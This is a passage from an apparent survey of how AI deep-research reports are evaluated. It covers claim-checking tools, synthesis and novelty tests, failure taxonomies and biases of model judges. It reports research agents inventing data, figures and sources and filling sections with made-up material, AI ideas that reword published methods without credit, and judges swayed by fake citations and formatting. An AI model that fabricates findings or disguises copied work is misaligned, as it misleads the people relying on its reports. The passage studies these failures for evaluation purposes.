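*DEER* tries to trace uncited claims, like the eight in the example report, to citations elsewhere in the same report. A model sorts every claim into one of six types. Three types can be checked: claims with their own citation, claims with evidence in the same section, and claims with evidence in an earlier section. The other three are structural remarks, statements that need no source, and specific claims with no source anywhere.

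In an example from *DEER*, one sentence says solar cells have passed 45% efficiency in the laboratory and cites a source. The next says the improvement comes from layering different materials but has no citation, so the software traces it back to the first sentence and checks it against the same source. A third says the panels can withstand a category 4 hurricane. Nothing earlier covers that, so the software leaves the claim unverified.

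In a test on 131 such claims, tracing had 71% precision and 74% recall against the citations people had identified. The simpler method of taking every citation from a small window of nearby text had 68% precision and 80% recall.

*DEER* calls its main result "claim factuality", but the score measures how many claims the report's own sources support, and it leaves out claims with no traceable source. The example report would score 24 out of 32, or 75%, and the evaluator would not learn whether the eight uncited claims are true.

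*DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches the web for evidence on both cited and uncited statements. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), *ReportBench* also checks uncited statements this way. In *DeepResearchEval*, an agent running GPT-5-mini splits each report into parts, picks out statements about things like numbers, dates, events and people, and labels each one right, wrong or unknown based on the evidence it finds. The table gives the results for nine systems, each of which wrote 100 reports between August and November 2025.

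| Deep-research system (2025) | Statements per report | Right | Wrong | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 58 | 82% | 4% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 77% | 5% | 19% |
| DeepSeek | 25 | 76% | 7% | 16% |
| OpenAI | 46 | 76% | 6% | 18% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37 | 72% | 9% | 17% |
| Doubao | 81 | 70% | 9% | 21% |
| Grok 4 | 47 | 62% | 12% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57 | 61% | 11% | 29% |
| Perplexity | 61 | 59% | 15% | 26% |

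Every system had more unknown statements than wrong ones. The headline score is the share of right statements, so unknown and wrong statements lower it equally. If the checker couldn't settle four of the true claims in the example report, the score would fall from 75% to 65%, although the report would be no less accurate. Counting wrong statements can also mislead. DeepSeek had the fewest per report (1.8), but its reports were short, and it had a higher share of wrong statements than OpenAI or Gemini.

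Four experts labelled 80 of the statements, and the checker's labels matched theirs on 73%, counting "wrong" and "unknown" as one category. Another expert, helped by GPT-5.2, then re-examined 20 disagreements and sided with the checker in 70% of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the checker is close to human performance. But the second review covered only disagreements, so it couldn't reveal mistakes that the checker and the first experts shared.

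### DeepFact and its revisable answer key

Testing a fact-checker requires claims already known to be true or false, but the PhD-level specialists described earlier, working alone, correctly judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims. Huang and colleagues therefore built DeepFact-Bench, a benchmark whose answers a checker can challenge.

Each entry contains a sentence, the report it came from, a label and the reasons for the label. A sentence counts as supported only if the evidence covers every part of it and no equally credible source contradicts any part. Experts first labelled the sentences on their own. An AI checker then examined the same sentences and had to give evidence wherever it disagreed. The expert compared both sets of reasons and changed the label if the checker's reasons were stronger.

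The researchers ran three of these audits, each with a stronger checker, and the experts' accuracy on the 143 hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. In the first audit, the checker alone was right about 73% of the time, so the experts and checker together did better than either alone. The experts adopted the checker's answer in 80% of the cases where only the checker was right, and kept their own in 83% of the cases where only they were right. They knew that the checkers made mistakes but not how accurate each one was.

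The finished benchmark has 944 claims from 20 reports and took more than 400 hours of expert work. On the test claims, the first labelling took about two thirds of the experts' time and the three audits took the rest. An evaluator could save a little more time by auditing only three quarters of the disagreements. In a simulation, this gave a final accuracy of 89.5%, compared with 76.2% when a quarter were audited.

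Excluding the claims with deliberate errors, 27% of the test claims were unsupported. The rate in an ordinary report may be lower, because the researchers oversampled claims that an automated checker had flagged as doubtful.

### How DeepFact-Eval compares with other checkers

Huang and colleagues also built a checker, DeepFact-Eval. It checks each sentence as written, using the whole report as context, which avoids the errors that splitting and rewriting sentences can introduce. It then runs several Google searches, summarises the documents it finds and queries each one again about details the summary may have dropped. If there is still too little evidence, it searches once more before giving a verdict with reasons.

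The table compares it with SAFE and with GPT-Researcher, a research agent repurposed as a checker. All three ran on GPT-4.1. The last two columns give estimates of how each checker would handle the example report if it made errors at the same rates.

| Checker | Accuracy on DeepFact-Bench | True claims accepted, of 30 | False claims accepted, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 12 | 2 |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 30 | 7 or 8 |
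| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 26 | 2 |

DeepFact-Eval beat SAFE by 27.5 points and GPT-Researcher by 14.3. About 60% of the test claims are supported, so a checker that approved every claim would have beaten SAFE. SAFE rejects too many claims because a snippet often lacks the detail needed to confirm a technical claim, while GPT-Researcher accepts too many because it counts evidence on roughly the right topic as support.

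The scoring rule may exaggerate SAFE's weakness. SAFE judges individual facts, but the researchers failed a whole sentence if SAFE rejected any fact in it. If SAFE confirmed each true fact 80% of the time, a true sentence with four facts would pass only 41% of the time.

The answer key may also favour DeepFact-Eval. The second and third audits used it as the challenger, so some labels changed because an expert accepted its verdict. The hidden claims are a fairer test, since the researchers knew the answers in advance, and no other checker scored higher on them. DeepFact-Eval also agreed with 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, an older set of scientific claims that it had no part in making. It agreed with only 55% of the labels in ExpertQA, a set of AI answers to experts' questions, but when experts re-examined 30 of the disagreements without seeing either verdict, they agreed with DeepFact-Eval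 on 28.

DeepFact-Eval's mistakes often involve small details. It approved a claim that researchers had proposed training a special model to score long texts, because a later paper described their work that way. The original work had used existing models. In another case, it confirmed that a study had used three sets of questions but missed that the sentence wrongly described one set as requiring several steps of reasoning. It can also miss the document that would settle a claim.

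Careful checking is expensive. At December 2025 prices, DeepFact-Eval cost $1.16 per claim, or about $46 for the example report. Checking ten related claims together cut the report's cost to about $8 but lowered accuracy to 76.3%. The full version reached 87.2% accuracy with GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.1. Models from late 2026 may do better.

### Whether the checker repeats the writer's mistakes

A checker that searches the same web with a similar model may find the same bad page and accept its claims. The experiment with misleading documents offers some evidence of this. A second agent, with the same model and search results as the agent that wrote the report, checked the finished report claim by claim. Fewer reports endorsed the false conclusion after this check, but some still did.

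The same experiment also suggests that a separate check is worthwhile. Before the experiment, the researchers had five models examine every misleading document and kept only those that all five recognised as misleading. Three of the five models also ran the research agents, which then accepted many of the false conclusions. A model can evidently reject a claim when checking it is the only task, yet accept it in the middle of a long project. The initial check was also easier because the models could search the ordinary web for contrary evidence.

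The usual reply to the objection is that a label can be audited if the reasons for it are recorded. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that every key claim in a report should link to specific evidence, that contradictions should stay visible and that checking should take little effort. A person who sees that a "supported" verdict relies on one press release can challenge it without repeating the whole search. DeepFact's experts improved by comparing reasons.

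But DeepFact audits a label only when a checker disagrees with it, so it misses errors that the expert and the checker share. In the first audit, both were wrong on 11% of the hidden claims, and the experts corrected none of these errors. Huang and colleagues found a similar limit when AI agents did the auditing. The agents could combine the evidence already collected, but progress depended on a stronger checker finding more evidence.

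An evaluator can make shared errors less likely by checking the report with a different company's model and a different search engine, and by asking for a primary source for each important claim. A person should also check a random sample of the claims that the writer and the checker agree on, because reviewing only their disagreements would miss any errors they share.

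## Judging synthesis and novelty

The checks described so far test one claim at a time, so a report can pass them all and still draw a bad conclusion. Yu and colleagues list reconciling sources among the main challenges of deep research, and treat consistency across sources as a separate goal from factual grounding and completeness. To judge that consistency, an assessor has to compare the studies with each other, as the agent should have done.

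### Five questions about a synthesis

"Good synthesis" is too vague to mark, but an assessor can answer narrower questions:

1. **Same terms.** Does the report give the same details for each study, such as who took part and what the researchers compared?
2. **Conflict.** Does it notice where the studies disagree and explain why?
3. **Weight.** Does it rely more on the stronger studies?
4. **Uncertainty.** Does it say what remains unknown?
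5. **Conclusion.** Do the studies support the conclusion, including its scope?

Suppose that the agent finds three studies of phone bans, all invented for this example.

| Study | Pupils | Comparison | Exam scores after a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lowest-scoring quarter in 60 schools | Similar schools without a ban | Up 4 points |
| B | All pupils in 70 schools | Similar schools without a ban | No change, give or take 2 points |
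| C | All pupils in 4 schools | The same schools a year earlier | Up 9 points |

The agent could simply list them:

> Study A found that scores rose by 4 points after a ban. Study B, which covered 70 schools, found no change. Study C found a rise of 9 points.

It could reconcile them by sample and method:

> Studies A and B both used comparison schools, but A followed only the lowest-scoring quarter of pupils. If those pupils gained 4 points and the rest gained nothing, the average for all pupils would rise by 1 point, too little for study B to detect. Study C covered four schools and had no comparison group, so its 9-point gain may have other causes. Bans may help the lowest-scoring pupils, but no study measured other pupils separately.

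Or it could write something that only sounds like a reconciliation:

> The studies seem to conflict because they followed different pupils. Study A found a gain among the weakest pupils, study B found no harm on average, and study C found the largest gain. Bans therefore help struggling pupils without harming the rest.

| Question | List | Reconciliation | False reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|
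| Same terms | No | Yes | Partly |
| Conflict explained | No | Yes | Yes |
| Strong studies weigh more | No | Yes | No |
| Uncertainty stated | No | Yes | No |
| Conclusion follows | Draws none | Yes | No |

The false reconciliation is persuasive because it explains the conflict. To test its conclusion, an assessor can look for another result that fits the same numbers. If the weakest quarter gained 4 points and the overall average didn't move, the other pupils lost about 1.3 points on average. Study B's results are consistent with that loss, so "at no cost to the rest" doesn't follow. A citation checker could easily miss the problem, because each statement about a single study is accurate and the last sentence looks like a summary that needs no citation.

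The uncertainty question also needs a specific answer. *ConflictScore* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting evidence, includes a prompt instructing a model to hedge with phrases such as "some sources suggest". A report could hedge every sentence this way without mentioning that nobody has measured the stronger pupils.

### Deciding which findings are comparable

Two findings conflict only if they answer the same question under similar conditions. *ScholarStack* (2026), a system that stores research findings for agents to reuse, records a disagreement only when both requirements are met and describes differences of context separately. Studies A and B don't disagree by that rule.

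Models can get this step wrong because they expect a particular answer. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) presents 48 puzzles about 12 laboratories that had repeated some of one another's experiments. Some laboratories had accidentally swapped increases and decreases in all their results, and the model had to work out which laboratories they were. One answer fitted 23 of the 24 clues. Another fitted only 22 but could agree better with expected biology, depending on how the researchers wrote the reports. The table shows how often each model found the better-supported answer.

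| How the model received the clues | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| As formal statements | 96% | 90% |
| As lab reports, with expected biology favouring the weaker answer | 27% | 65% |
| As lab reports, with no such expectation | 79% | 77% |
| As in the second row, plus a request to formalise the problem | 44% | 88% |
| As in the fourth row, plus a sentence saying that two labs ran each experiment | 92% | 85% |

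Claude Opus 5 could solve the puzzle but usually chose the expected story when the evidence came as prose. Adding one sentence about the experiments' design more than doubled its success rate. The corresponding changes for GPT-5.6 Sol were small enough to be due to chance. Zeevi and colleagues don't claim that following the clues is always better science, since a researcher may have good reason to doubt a surprising record. Still, the result is a reason to make an agent state which studies it treated as comparable, and a model judge may need the same instruction.

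Weighing studies by quality is also hard for models. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) gave 24 models the studies behind medical systematic reviews, which weigh all the evidence on a question by a fixed method. Even the leading models failed to match the reviews' conclusions in at least 37% of cases. Poor searching can't be the cause, because the models were given the right studies. One weakness was a lack of scepticism about badly designed studies, which would lead a model to give study C full weight. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the test needs repeating on current ones.

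### Getting assessors to agree

*ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) divides a report's logic into eight parts. Three cover how the report supports its conclusions: whether it has enough relevant evidence, explains how the evidence leads to the conclusion, and includes limits and counterarguments. The other five cover matters such as a clear central position and internal consistency.

Three trained people compared pairs of reports under different instructions. With no criteria, their agreement on the better report was 0.37 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fixed definitions of the eight parts raised it to 0.67, and questions that a model had tailored to each pair raised it only slightly more, to 0.71. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having definitions, which take little work to provide. The tailored questions may also miss a conflict that neither report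 mentions, because the model writes them after reading the two reports.

Internal consistency remained the hardest part to judge, and agreement was 0.42 even with tailored questions. Contradictory statements in a long report can be many pages apart. An assessor can find them more easily by first copying every number, definition and conclusion into one list.

*ReportLogic* deliberately does not assess whether a report's facts are true, so a well-argued report built on false evidence could score highly. Synthesis and accuracy therefore need separate scores. *MiroEval* (2026) found only a weak correlation between the two across deep-research systems. *DEER* has a model judge the whole document for synthesis while a separate process verifies the claims.

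*DeepSynth-Eval* (2026) is more mechanical. It turns expert surveys into checklists of facts and structural requirements for 96 questions. These checklists are easier to mark consistently, but the bare list of three studies above would do well on the factual items. According to *AI for Auto-Research*, the main open challenge is finding automated measures that agree with experts across subjects and writing styles.

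### FINDER and the DEFT list of failures

Classifying the ways in which reports fail gives a developer more to work with than a synthesis score. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, did this with about 1,000 reports. Their benchmark, FINDER, takes the 100 questions of *DeepResearch Bench* and adds stricter instructions and 419 checklist items. Their list of failures, DEFT, came from grounded theory, a method that builds categories from the material instead of fixing them in advance:

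1. **Name the failures.** Five models from different companies read records of the agents' work and named each kind of failure. After merging similar names and dropping rare ones, 51 remained.
2. **Group them.** Over three rounds, the researchers reduced these to 14 types. In each round, three experts labelled a sample of 24 or 54 records separately and then discussed their differences.
3. **Find the broad stages.** The researchers sorted the 14 types into reasoning, retrieval and generation.

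They then examined 36 records from two agents that they had held back, and found no failure that needed a new type.

| Stage | Share of failures | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 28.1% | Shallow analysis (11.1%), misunderstood request (10.6%), rigid plan (5.6%), narrow scope (0.9%) |
| Retrieval | 33.1% | Too little outside information (16.3%), no verification (8.7%), failure to integrate sources (2.9%), poor presentation of evidence (2.9%), mishandled information (2.3%) |
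| Generation | 38.8% | Invented content (19.0%), wrong style or format (10.7%), lack of rigour (4.3%), padding (2.5%), poor structure (2.3%) |

The largest type, labeled "strategic content fabrication" in the paper, covers invented methods, data and cases that look like research. The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* describes a report that credited an investment fund with an annual return of exactly 30.2% over 20 years, a figure that doesn't appear to be public. The word "strategic" suggests an intention to deceive, which can't be established from the reports. The 19% is a share of the failures, not of the reports or their claims.

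Some of FINDER's tasks may encourage agents to make things up more than simpler requests would. One requires a paper of at least 6,000 words with at least 30 peer-reviewed references, and another calls for interviews with five to eight industry experts. When Perplexity's agent couldn't reach the databases it needed for a task on corrosion, it kept to its plan and filled the sections with made-up material.

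The classification is fairly reliable for the three stages. Gemini 2.5 Flash and four human experts reached an average agreement of 0.82 for one agent and 0.85 for another, where 1 is perfect agreement. Those figures don't measure how reliably a model can separate the 14 types, which the 19% depends on.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents struggle more with integrating evidence than with understanding the task. Their percentages support this only if integration problems include shallow analysis and lack of rigour, which bring the total to 18% of failures. Failure to integrate sources accounts for 2.9% on its own, far less than misunderstood requests. *ResearchRubrics* also found that reports often lost marks for weak reasoning about sources.

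FINDER's checklists don't catch much of the invented content. Kimi K2 met 67% of the checklist items and Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research met 63%. But working backwards from the paper's scoring formula gives about 87 generation failures in 100 tasks for Kimi K2 and 29 for Gemini.

### Three meanings of "new"

A report on phone bans may tell a minister something that every education researcher already knows, so it is new only to the reader. It may combine two known results that nobody had connected, or it may make a claim that is new to the whole field. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) counts new combinations as novel but places them in the middle of a five-point scale, below ideas with wholly new elements.

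Each meaning of novelty needs its own test. To judge whether a report is new to its intended readers, an evaluator can ask them what they knew before they opened it. To judge whether a combination is new, the evaluator has to search for each part and then for both parts in one source. If the report claims an idea is new to the field, the evaluator has to search for earlier statements of it in different words, experts have to compare it with the closest works, and later research eventually has to confirm the claim. A search can prove that an idea is old, but it can't prove that the idea is new, because it may have missed the right paper.

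### Expert ratings and reworded papers

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the best-known expert comparison of AI and human research ideas in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They paid 49 researchers to write one idea each about prompting language models, and had an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet produce 49 ideas on the same topics. A model rewrote all the ideas in one style to hide their origin. Reviewers from a pool of 79 experts rated the AI ideas more novel, at 5.64 out of 10 against 4.84 for the human ideas.

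The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Most of the researchers came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers in half and compared which ideas each half ranked at the top and bottom, the halves agreed 56.1% of the time, against 50% by chance.

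Reviewers who rate novelty may not look hard for copied work. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to assume that AI research documents reused earlier work and to find the source. The 50 documents included 36 new proposals from Si and colleagues' agent and 14 showcase examples from earlier studies. The experts traced 24% of the documents to earlier papers whose authors confirmed the match. Another six documents resembled papers whose authors the researchers couldn't reach. Including them raises the total to 36%.

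One of the confirmed cases was a showcase example from Si and colleagues' study. The original reviewers had not noticed that it followed a published method step by step but used new terms, such as "resonance graph" for "weighted adjacency matrix".

Experts who expect copying will also see some that isn't there. In the study's table, source authors assessed 18 suspected documents and lowered six of the scores below the threshold. The 24% also includes documents that mixed methods from two or three papers without credit. Some of these may be new combinations, in which case the fault is missing attribution. Documents that closely copied one or two papers made up 14%.

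Software did worse than the experts. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 papers as new proposals. Given the original paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o recognised about 89% of the copies. When they had to search for the original, Claude detected 51% and GPT-4o 69%, so finding the source is harder than recognising the copy. The plagiarism service Turnitin and the literature tool OpenScholar detected none of the 36 copies they were given.

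### Automated novelty checks in 2026

A novelty check must reject old ideas without rejecting good new ones. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested seven existing checks and their own, ClaimNov, on both tasks. They disguised each of 95 recent papers as a proposal in four ways and gave every check a small pool of earlier work that included the original paper. Then they removed the original, so the same proposal should pass. They also used 400 AI ideas that contained a contribution researchers later published.

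| Check | Disguised papers rejected, of 380 | Rejected with the original removed, of 380 | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter from the 2024 idea agent | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |

The filter in Si and colleagues' agent caught every copy because it rejected almost everything. The same filter, with an older model and a live search, had discarded only about 1% of proposals in Gupta and Pruthi's study. A novelty verdict means little unless readers know which model made it and which papers the proposal was compared with.

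ClaimNov splits a proposal into its separate contributions, finds the closest earlier claims and rates how fully they cover each one. A stronger model then judges the whole proposal. This helps with work that is only partly new. When Liu and colleagues added one borrowed contribution to each of 100 new ideas, ClaimNov still accepted 91 and CoI-Agent accepted 76, although ClaimNov ranked the borrowed paper first in only 25 cases. On wholly copied or wholly new ideas, the two checks did not differ significantly. The search pool always contained the original of each copied idea, so the test left out most of the searching that Gupta and Pruthi's tools failed at.

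A model can give a convincing explanation for a novelty score that is wrong. Schopf and Färber collected 1,381 ideas from conference submissions, along with reviewers' novelty scores and reasons. GPT-5 reproduced most of the reviewers' arguments, but its scores were off by an average of 0.93 points on the five-point scale. Giving every idea in the test set a 3 would have reduced the average error to 0.86. None of the seven models tested correctly identified any of the ideas that reviewers considered not novel at all.

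### Waiting for results

Carrying out an idea tests it better than asking for another opinion does. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, the follow-up to the blind comparison, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours on each. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | Novelty, idea only | Novelty, finished project | Overall, idea only | Overall, finished project |
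|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ideas (24) | 5.8 | 4.7 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Human ideas (19) | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on every measure that both rounds used. The AI ideas ended slightly behind, but there were so few projects that this gap could be due to chance. Reviewers of the bare ideas had often assumed that a method would work, while reviewers of the projects could see weak results and missing comparisons. The researchers had changed only experimental details, so the drop in novelty scores suggests that the first ratings partly reflected how promising an idea sounded.

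Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, instead matched AI ideas with papers from the following 30 months and scored the ideas by those papers' citations and venues. Ideas that a model judge rated as more novel tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.29. Some of them may have needed more than 30 months to catch on, in which case they would have scored zero. Even so, the result doesn't support using a model's novelty ratings to predict later impact.

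### When novelty should earn no marks

A literature review can be excellent without saying anything new to its field, since a second team that weighed the same studies carefully should reach much the same conclusion. The medical test described above counts a departure from the published review as an error. A departure is sometimes an improvement, but the agent then has to show what the earlier reviewers missed.

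Rewarding novelty without checking truth favours invented findings, because they don't appear in earlier papers. *LigBench* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, bases 70% of its novelty score on how little an idea resembles existing papers and 30% on a model's estimate. Suppose an agent invents the finding that phone bans work only in schools with a morning assembly. If the finding gets 9 out of 10 for dissimilarity and 6 from the model, its novelty score is 8.1. An accurate summary of known results would score 2.6 if it got 2 and 4 on the same measures.

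*LigBench* rates soundness separately, and an evaluator of research reports needs a similar safeguard. A claim should earn marks for novelty only after it passes the checks for support and truth. Of the three paragraphs about phone bans, the false reconciliation contains the most original claim, that bans have no downside for other pupils, but that claim should earn no marks for novelty.

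## Combining the checks into a score

An evaluator who has checked two reports' references, citations, facts, coverage and synthesis still has to decide which report is better. The answer can depend on how the evaluator marks each quality and on how far a high mark for one quality can make up for a low mark for another.

### One overall mark

The simplest design, which works badly, is to give a model judge the question, the report and a description of each score, and ask for one number. According to the conference slides for *LiveResearchBench*, a judge that scored reports from 1 to 5 matched human judgement less than half the time. *LiveResearchBench* itself reports under 60% agreement for single ratings on scales such as 0 to 10, even with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 as judges. The judges gave shallow reasons, such as "overall well written". After judging a report good overall, they rarely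 checked the details, so they missed errors and scored it too high.

Du and colleagues had the same problem in early tests, where judges gave almost every report a high mark. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test of judges for research reports, found that judges who marked reports separately often gave equal marks to reports of clearly different quality, or even ranked them in the wrong order.

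### Comparing two reports

In a pairwise comparison, the judge compares two reports and picks the better one, so it can't just give both an 8. *LiveResearchBench* uses this method for depth of analysis. The judge gives each report up to five points on each of five criteria, such as tracing causes and questioning assumptions. It then reads the pair again in the opposite order, and the researchers average the two results. A lead of one point or less counts as a tie.

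A win rate against a fixed opponent depends on how good that opponent is, and a bad report can still win against a worse one. Comparing every agent with every other avoids relying on one opponent but takes many more readings. Ten agents make 45 pairs, or 90 readings per question if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

### Marking against a reference report

RACE, the method that Du and colleagues use in *DeepResearch Bench*, compares every report with the same reference report and turns the result into a number:

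1. **Weigh.** The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the question and decides how much each of four qualities should count: comprehensiveness, depth, instruction following and readability. It does this several times, and RACE averages the weights.
2. **List.** For each quality, the judge writes criteria that suit the question and gives each criterion a weight.
3. **Mark.** The judge reads the new report and the reference together and marks both on every criterion.
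4. **Combine.** RACE works out a weighted total for each report and puts the two totals into a formula.

Score = 100 × new report's total ÷ (new report's total + reference's total)

A score of 50 therefore means the new report is as good as the reference. If the reference earns 8 out of 10, a report that also earns 8 scores 50, one that earns 4 scores 33, and one that earns a perfect 10 scores only 56. The formula compresses the scores of good reports into a narrow range, so a small gap in score reflects a larger gap in marks. The last column below reverses the formula to estimate each report's marks as a share of the reference's.

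| Agent (April–May 2025) | RACE score | Approximate share of the reference's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.9 | 96% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 47.0 | 89% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 73% |
| Grok Deeper Search | 40.2 | 67% |

Gemini and OpenAI scored just below 50 on *DeepResearch Bench* because their reports were nearly as good as the references. *ResearchRubrics* misreads this scale when it cites scores below 50, alongside its own result of under 68%, as further evidence that leading agents fall far short.

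The references have a weakness: Gemini's agent wrote them in April 2025, a Gemini model judged the reports, and Gemini's agent ranked first. *ResearchRubrics* objects to this circularity. Still, the references help the judge. Without them, its agreement with experts on which of two reports was better fell from 71.3% to 66.6%, while removing all the weights lowered it by only 0.2 points.

RACE also doesn't measure whether sources support the claims. None of its four qualities covers this, and it strips the citation formatting before scoring because long citations interfere with the judging. Du and colleagues report the results of their citation check, FACT, in separate columns, so a reader who looks only at the RACE total will miss them.

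### Weighted criteria with penalties

*ResearchRubrics* replaces the reference report with a list of 20 to 43 criteria for each of its 101 questions. One person drafts the question and criteria, a second sends them back until they are good enough, and a third makes the final changes. The paper calls these people experts, meaning they have a strong technical background, are good at designing tasks, and know the subject, though they aren't necessarily specialists in it.

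Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5. Criteria weighted ±4 or ±5 are mandatory, and the rest are optional. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, such as a factual error or a digression. The judge scores each criterion 1 if the report meets it fully, 0.5 if it meets it partly and 0 if it doesn't meet it at all.

Score = sum of (weight × verdict) for all criteria ÷ sum of the positive weights

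The paper's example is a report on whether social media has been good for society. Three of its criteria are covering at least five areas of life (+5), discussing regulation (+3) and making sweeping claims about mental health without citations (−4). The report meets the first, misses the second and partly meets the third, so it earns 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 points out of a possible 8, or 37.5%. Yes-or-no marking treats "partly" as "no", which removes the penalty and raises the score to 62.5%.

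For whole reports, partial credit usually helps:

| Agent (2025) | With partial credit | Yes or no only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 56.6% | 48.7% |

Unstated requirements were the biggest reason the agents scored below 68%. For example, someone who asks about a medical treatment will also expect to read about its side effects. Unmet requirements of this kind made up 45% to 49% of the criteria an agent failed in tasks that included them. Synthesis made up 25% to 29% of the failed criteria in tasks that tested it. These shares depend partly on how many criteria of each kind the experts wrote.

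Model judges matched people's verdicts much less closely when partial credit was added as a third option. Some drop is inevitable, since three options leave more room to disagree than two. Adding short examples to the criteria improved agreement by one to three points, but having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it by about 20 points under yes-or-no marking. An evaluator who wants longer criteria should therefore have a person write them.

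### A different method for each quality

After its single ratings failed, *LiveResearchBench* chose a separate method for each quality. It averages the marks that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 give the reports.

| Quality | What the judge does | Reported agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Answers ten yes-or-no questions | 98.3% |
| Coverage | Answers a yes-or-no checklist written for the task | 100% |
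| Consistency | Lists contradictions, which cost marks | 82.0% |
| Citing of claims | Lists claims without a proper citation, which cost marks | 85.9% |
| Depth of analysis | Compares two reports | 92.5% |
| Citation accuracy | Opens each link, then tests relevance and support | 87.1% |

The paper describes these as four protocols: checklists, error counts, pairwise comparison and a "rubric tree" for the links. All four make the judge look for particular things before scoring, a step judges skipped when they gave a single rating.

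The figures probably overstate the improvement, because they measure something easier. For presentation and coverage, a person answered each question, read the judges' answers and reasons, and chose the judge they agreed with most. The 98.3% and 100% are the shares of cases in which they chose Gemini, GPT-5 or both. For consistency, people confirmed 82% of 128 contradictions the judges listed, which doesn't show how many the judges missed.

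Error counts also penalise longer reports. The example report on phone bans has eight uncited claims, which would give it a citation score of 60 out of 100. A report twice as long with the same share of uncited claims would have 16 and score 20. Dividing the number of errors by the number of claims would remove this effect.

### What sways a model judge

A judge is biased if its verdicts depend on something irrelevant to quality. Three studies from 2026 measured such bias by changing the style of short answers.

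*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on pairs of answers in which the wrong answer had a feature that could mislead judges into choosing it, such as a fake citation. A typical fake citation named a doctor at MIT and a 2025 study. The table shows how often each judge still chose the right answer.

| Attraction of the wrong answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
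|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citations | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |
| Extra length | 94.0% | 95.0% | 76.4% |
| Confident tone | 99.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Professional formatting | 97.6% | 95.2% | 91.2% |

The judges made the most mistakes on answers with fabricated citations, where Gemma did no better than chance. Yin and colleagues don't report the judges' accuracy on the unaltered answers, so some of the mistakes may come from gaps in their factual knowledge.

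Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts flipped when the worse answer gained a feature such as length or formatting and the better one lost it. Length flipped 30.5% of o4-mini's correct verdicts, formatting 13.7%, an assertive tone 10.3% and citations 5.6%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more sensitive to formatting (22.1%) than to length (11.2%). The citation figure may understate the effect because Zhou and colleagues discarded pairs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer preferred the better answer, which probably removed many of the pairs most likely to fool a strong judge.

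Formatting had a much larger effect when nothing else separated the answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) paired answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings, bold text and lists. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the formatted answer minus the share for the plain one, so a fair judge scores 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.68, Llama 3.3 scored 0.40 and GPT-4o scored 0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five AI judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

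Together, the studies suggest that formatting rarely makes a strong judge prefer a wrong answer to a right one, but often determines which answer it prefers when the two are close in quality. Leading agents tend to be close in quality, so formatting could affect their ranking.

Soumik also tested the effect of length by padding answers without adding facts. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the padded versions (0.44 and 0.40), GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter ones (−0.12). Evaluators therefore need to test the judge they use rather than assume it favours long answers.

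Research reports are far longer than the answers in these studies. The 200 reports in one part of *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) had a median length of about 9,600 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Evidence on how length relates to scores is mixed for reports of this kind. In the financial reports that Wang and colleagues studied, a report about 2.7 times as long as another scored 9.2 points higher with one judge and 5.7 points higher with a second. Longer reports may contain more information, and padding had no detectable effect in the test described earlier. *DEER* found almost no correlation between length and quality scores in 800 reports.

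*DeepResearch RewardBench* classified the mistakes judges made when evaluating research reports. The most common, at 63.5%, was marking a report on features unrelated to the main criteria. Overlooking missing or fictional references made up 7.7%, as did mistaking length and layout for depth.

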